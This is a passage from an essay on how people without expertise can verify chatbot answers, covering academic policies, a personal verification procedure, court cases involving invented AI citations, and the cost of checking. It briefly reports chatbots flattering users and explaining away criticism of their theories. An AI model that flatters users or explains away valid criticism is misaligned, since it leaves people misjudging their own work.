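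But anyone can read the companies' published data policies. According to the guidance itself, turning off the chat history in ChatGPT or Gemini should keep judges' data out of training, which would be odd advice if Claude's claim about the default were true. So a reader with no technical knowledge could have found a reason to doubt Claude's correction, though not enough evidence to show that the original warning was right.

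The lawyer Aleksandr Tiulkanov published a more general rule in 2023, as a flowchart for deciding whether ChatGPT is safe for a task. UNESCO reprinted it, and university library guides such as ACU's *AI basics* and Capilano University's *AI inaccuracy* reproduce it. It has three questions:

1. Does it matter whether the output is true? If not, ChatGPT is safe to use.
2. Do you have the expertise to verify the output? If not, it is unsafe.
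3. Are you able and willing to take full responsibility for any inaccuracies you miss? If not, it is unsafe. If so, you may use it, but must verify every word and sentence.

This works well for someone producing a document, such as a student or a junior lawyer. The question about responsibility is needed alongside the one about expertise because a trainee might be able to check a contract clause but be in no position to compensate the client for an error. The research repository arXiv holds authors to a similar standard. Maruccia (2026) reports that anyone who signs a paper there takes full responsibility for its contents, however they produced them. Authors who leave clear signs of unchecked AI text, such as a chatbot's offer to make changes, face a one-year ban.

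The computer scientist Peter Purgathofer found the flowchart dangerously simplified. He complained, among other things, that "safe" is ambiguous, since the company behind the chatbot may collect and use whatever people type.

The flowchart is also too strict about answers that non-experts can check. A voter doesn't need expertise to compare a registration deadline with the election office's page. Because its first question allows only yes or no, the flowchart handles a question about a boiler noise the same way as one about a blood thinner. It is least helpful to someone who has missed a dose of a blood thinner and has nobody to ask. That person would learn only that using ChatGPT is unsafe, when doing nothing might be worse.

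### Who stands behind the text

People who receive a text can't see how carefully the sender checked it. The organisers of STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, will therefore require evidence that authors understand their own work. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. Such authors could not answer basic questions after a talk, and the conference exists partly so that researchers can learn from one another.

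Each STOC submission needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author, visible on screen, explains the main results and the ideas behind the proofs. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a paper without a video counts as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

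The organisers also limited each author to five submissions. They had received about 800 papers in each of the two previous years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, or perhaps many more without new rules. The public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, has 1,665, which is above the expected range, but nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the rules.

The video suits an institution with expert reviewers and more submissions than it can study closely, because making one takes the author time. But it tests understanding, and an author who understands an argument thoroughly can still miss a sign error in it. An author may also give a bad talk about a theorem that a computer has verified. STOC can accept losing such a paper because it wants good talks as well as true theorems. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true is better off looking at the computer check.

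A patient could use the same idea by trying to explain the chatbot's answer to a friend who asks questions. A patient who can't say why the supplement should be harmless will learn that they are deferring to the chatbot. Being able to explain it shows only that they understood the chatbot's explanation, which may be wrong.

Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, proposed a stricter rule in July 2026. He doesn't want AI-written emails about philosophy, and thinks journals should reject AI-written submissions. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* quotes his argument at length. He grants that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it. But he argues that readers have limited time and often can't judge details outside their own specialty, so they need "evidence about evidence", or signs that a text deserves attention.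 He thinks one such sign is that an expert chose the words.

He thinks an expert's approval of an AI draft is weaker evidence because people reading a finished sentence easily accept an approximate word. Experts may also not know everything that guides their own word choice, so they can't check whether a draft reflects it. He doesn't object to every use of AI in philosophical writing.

Several philosophers replied in the comments. Dale Miller pointed out that acceptance by a top journal is strong evidence that a paper is worth reading, so it is unclear why the journal should also care who wrote it. Eli Alshanetsky agreed that an expert's choice of words is valuable, but objected that editors have no public way to verify that the expert chose them and would have to rely on pledges and suspicion. Matthew Braham said that colleagues had scored between 53% and 66% on a test of detecting AI text.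 The test used hotel reviews, which are short and formulaic, so editors might do better with a whole philosophy paper.

Braham also asked whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be worth reading if an AI had found it. Mathematicians can accept November's AI-assisted proof without knowing who wrote which line, because a computer has checked it. Philosophers have no such checker, so Schwitzgebel's argument is stronger in philosophy than in mathematics. It should be strongest for readers who can't check an argument themselves or rely on someone who has checked it.

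Another commenter had asked Claude to continue a half-written paper and sometimes couldn't follow the result. The commenter would have assumed that a human author's hard passage made sense and was worth the struggle, but didn't have that confidence in Claude's writing. Novices have this problem all the time, since most expert writing is hard for them. When a pharmacist says something puzzling, they can usually assume it makes sense and ask what it means. A chatbot's puzzling remark may have no good explanation, but the chatbot will still produce one if asked.

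A reader who already has more good papers than they can get through loses little by rejecting AI text without reading it. This rule doesn't suit a patient who asked a chatbot because they had nothing else to read.

### When the user already believes the answer

A person who already believes an answer is badly placed to judge whether they have checked it enough. The blogger eggsyntax (2025), in *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, wrote for people in Allan Brooks's position, who think that a chatbot has helped them to a major discovery. The post, on the web forum LessWrong, recommends three steps:

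1. Give a written summary to a different model that has no memory of the earlier conversations, and ask for a critical analysis. Do not mention that the work is yours. Decide how much weight to give the answer before you see it.
2. State a hypothesis that could turn out to be false, publish what it predicts, and run an experiment to test it.
3. Only then write a short, clear version and politely ask other people for feedback.

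The post also warns against showing a critical answer to the first chatbot, which will probably explain the criticism away. This is good advice, though the second model is still only a limited check. In the comments, eggsyntax planned to stop recommending Gemini because its answers were too often flattering, even with the suggested wording. But Gemini was also the model that finally told Brooks his theory was almost certainly false, so a user can't rely on any particular model for an honest answer.

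One commenter thought it would be better to engage with the second model's arguments than to decide in advance how much weight to give them. eggsyntax replied that people who have been fooled have usually had plenty of feedback on details, and easily dismiss an unwelcome verdict unless they have committed themselves beforehand. The commenter is right about physicists, who can judge an objection to a physics theory on its merits, but eggsyntax is right about amateurs who can't, because they will probably judge it by whether it is welcome.

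Charlie Steiner objected that plenty of real science has no hypothesis or experiment, and that step two might look like an attempt to shut amateurs out, but he agreed that completing the steps is a great way to win over sceptical scientists because it saves them work.

One reader reported finding the post while working on such a project and feeling crushed by how well the project matched the warning signs. But the reader believed the AI had only organised ideas that were already there, half-decided that the post did not apply, and carried on. The experts the reader wrote to never answered, so the reader decided to submit the work for peer review, where somebody would have to evaluate it. This is understandable, but it adds to the flood of papers that STOC's organisers are trying to control.

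### A short procedure

None of these rules covers every user, but their best parts fit together:

1. Before asking, decide what would count as a check and what you will do if the answer fails it.
2. Decide what you stand to lose if you rely on a wrong answer, and what you stand to lose if you ignore a right one.
3. Make the check. If you can't, narrow the question to something that you, or somebody you can reach, can settle.
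4. If that fails too, keep the answer only as a lead. Label it unverified and don't pass it on as fact.

The first step comes from the LessWrong post. After reading a fluent answer, people may start to think a weaker check is enough, such as asking the chatbot whether it is sure. Nobody has tested this step on ordinary questions, though Liu and colleagues' finding about people who read the task first is mildly encouraging.

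The second step replaces the flowchart's yes-or-no question about whether truth matters. A user asking about a recipe or a boiler noise will often find that neither mistake would do much harm, and can skip the remaining steps. The third step drops the requirement for expertise, since many checks don't need it.

The label in the fourth step is mainly for other people. Suppose the patient tells a sister, who takes the same medicine, that the supplement is fine. If she then asks a chatbot and gets the same answer, she will think two sources agree, when there may have been only one. Saying "A chatbot said so and I couldn't check" is just as easy and doesn't mislead her. The label also helps the patient, who in six months may remember the answer but not where it came from.

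A user who has to act on a lead, because waiting would do harm, should still treat it as unverified and follow it up as soon as possible.

### The supplement question

Before asking the chatbot whether the combination is safe, the patient decides to check the answer only with a pharmacist or against a statement about this supplement in the medicine's leaflet or on an official medicines page. Another chatbot's agreement won't count as a check. If either check turns up a warning, the patient won't take the capsule.

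Acting on a wrong "yes" could cause a bleed or a clot, while ignoring a correct one only means the patient goes without an optional supplement for a few days.

The chatbot then says that the combination is generally fine at normal doses. The leaflet doesn't mention the supplement, so the patient can't use it to check this answer. They copy the ingredients and amounts from the bottle and list every medicine they take. They save a note on their phone that reads "chatbot says OK, not checked", and don't take the supplement before speaking to the pharmacist. On Monday they ask the pharmacist whether this product is safe with those medicines, and whether anything else matters.

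Suppose the patient lives in a remote village with no pharmacist. Somebody who can reach a chatbot can often reach a telephone health line, such as NHS 111 in England, and should try that first. If nobody answers, the patient should still not take the capsule. Even if no pharmacist ever becomes available, the patient loses only the benefit of the supplement.

The missed dose of the blood thinner is different, because both taking the medicine late and skipping it can do harm. The patient decides to count the leaflet as a check, since leaflets usually have a section on missed doses. If the leaflet is lost, the patient looks for the official version online and rings the health line. They ask the chatbot only if all of this fails, and they make the question as narrow as possible by giving the exact name of the medicine, the dose and how many hours ago it was due.

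If the patient thinks the answer is probably right, and more likely to be right than their own guess, they should follow it. They should also write down what they took and when, and tell a clinic as soon as they can. A patient with signs of bleeding needs emergency help regardless of the chatbot's answer.

### Whether people follow such rules

Courts are a good place to look because lawyers already have a duty to check what they file, and their opponents have a motive to find mistakes. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of decisions about AI-generated falsehoods in court, usually citations of cases that don't exist. On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States (Vaquill, 2026).

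Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, with some exceptions where the use of AI was unconfirmed. It leaves out errors that nobody noticed and filings that people prepared with AI and checked properly. The total therefore shows that many people break the rule, but not what share do.

Reports disagree about whether AI hallucinations in court filings are becoming more frequent. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an acceleration, from 526 American cases in the database for all of 2025 to 574 for the first half of 2026. But Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports that the worldwide number fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Both reports can be right if the first quarter had an unusually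 high number of cases.

The recent fall might mean people have started to check. Better models could also have caused it, though *Who Checks the Citations?* (June 2026) found no consistent decline in invented legal citations across eight generations of ChatGPT.

Some lawyers don't check AI output even after a clear warning. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana attorney who wrote a brief with Claude. A law clerk found invented quotations in the first draft. The attorney asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it, and the judge found seven more quotations that were false or misrepresented. The attorney had to pay $1,000 and take a three-hour course.

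In an analysis by the company LawDistrict, cited by Legal Reader, 60% of the American cases involved people without lawyers. The judges' guidance acknowledges that a chatbot may be the only source of advice these people have, and that they rarely have the skills to verify legal information. Prince, in *AI and the evolving risks to justice*, quotes the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos as saying that almost every individual without a lawyer now uses AI.

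Courts hold people without lawyers to much the same duty as professionals. Mondaq's *New High Court Practice Direction On The Responsible Use Of GenAI* (2026) describes an Irish rule, in force since September, under which everyone must verify that the cases they cite exist and support their point. In England, the Administrative Court's 2026 guide also covers people without lawyers. Lancefield's *New Judicial Review Guidance Explained* (2026) lists the possible penalties for careless use of AI, which include costs, losing the claim and referral to the police.

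A layperson can carry out part of this duty. Of the 3,609 errors that LawDistrict examined, 53% were nonexistent cases, 20% were false quotations and 26% were misdescriptions of real cases. Anyone with access to the judgments can look up a case and search its text for a quotation. Those two checks would have caught nearly three-quarters of these errors. They would probably catch a smaller share of all errors, since a judge is more likely to notice a nonexistent case than a subtle misreading of a real one.

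A litigant is much less likely to catch a misdescription, because that requires understanding what the court decided. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) warns that tools which check only whether a case exists will miss these errors. Software that tries to catch them isn't yet a good substitute for a lawyer. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, the best automated checker scored 68.8% on a measure that combines how many errors it finds with how many of its alarms are correct, and every system had the most trouble with misdescriptions.

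So the judges' remark is too pessimistic about invented cases but right about much of the rest. Litigants who can't afford a lawyer can't easily follow the advice not to rely on an AI answer, because they may then have no legal argument at all. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil courts in England and Wales, seems to have seen this problem. Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026) reports that the council called for urgent guidance for people without lawyers, even though its review didn't cover them.

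Outside court, people who rely on AI legal advice rarely mention checking it. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) analysed 153 accounts that Reddit users had posted about using such advice. A minority compared several models and some asked other Reddit users before acting, but most accounts did not mention any check. Some of those people may have checked without saying so, but more likely, many relied on how professional the advice sounded, as the study suggests.

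There is only weak evidence that anything makes people check more often. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students in India, and those who had come across invented citations reported checking more. The experience may have made them more careful, or they may have found the invented citations because they already checked more. A law school could test this by giving half its students an exercise with a fake case hidden in it and, a month later, counting how often each half looks up citations.

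The experiments described earlier tested whether people catch errors in answers they are shown, which is a slightly different question. Seeing the source seemed to help and general warnings did little, so a chatbot might do more good by showing the relevant passage beside its answer than by adding another reminder that it can make mistakes.

### Whether checking cancels the time saved

Even when people follow a rule, the effort may outweigh the benefit. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that this often happens when lawyers use AI. Models have no means of determining whether their output is true, and users can't see how it was produced. Because lawyers must not mislead a court, they have to verify the output by hand, and the more work they give to AI, the more they have to verify. Yuvaraj concludes that the net value is often negligible. In a newspaper commentary,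 *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, he calls this a hypothesis and doesn't rule out all use of AI by lawyers.

A practitioner's reply in Slaw, *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), objects that Yuvaraj has no measurements of the time involved. It adds that lawyers already verify the work of juniors and experts, that people make mistakes too, and that editing a mediocre draft is faster than starting from nothing. A commenter defended Yuvaraj, noting that a lawyer can waste a long time looking for a case that doesn't exist and that AI may omit something important.

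An example with hypothetical figures shows how much depends on omissions. Suppose a lawyer needs eight cases, which take three hours to find and fifteen minutes each to read, for a total of five hours. A chatbot lists ten cases almost at once, but two are invented, and the lawyer spends fifteen minutes on each of those before giving up. Reading the eight real cases still takes two hours, so the total is two and a half hours, half the original time. Slaw is right that most of the checking was part of the job anyway.

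But the lawyer also needs to know whether the list has missed a decisive case on the other side. If the only way to find out is to repeat the original three-hour search, the total rises to five and a half hours, longer than working without the chatbot. Yuvaraj's conclusion therefore holds when checking an answer means redoing the work, but not when checking is much quicker than producing the answer.

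Lawyers could save time by checking less if they knew which output to trust. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) discusses an American ethics opinion that allows less checking when earlier tests give a reasonable basis for relying on a tool. Few lawyers have such tests, and old results can mislead because a model can change while its name stays the same. A lawyer without such evidence must either check everything or take a considerable risk.

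The calculation is different for the patient, who would not have researched drug interactions alone. If the patient will ring the pharmacist whatever the chatbot answers, asking the chatbot first saves no time in finding out whether the capsule is safe. Asking can still be worthwhile if it alerts a patient who would otherwise have swallowed the capsule without consulting anyone, or helps them put a clearer question to the pharmacist.

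LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* quotes Yuvaraj's view that the more important an output is, the more important it is to verify. Chatbots therefore save people without expertise the most time on questions where a mistake hardly matters or the answer takes a minute to check. Many everyday questions are like this, such as how to word an email or which formula adds up a column, and they don't need a four-step procedure.
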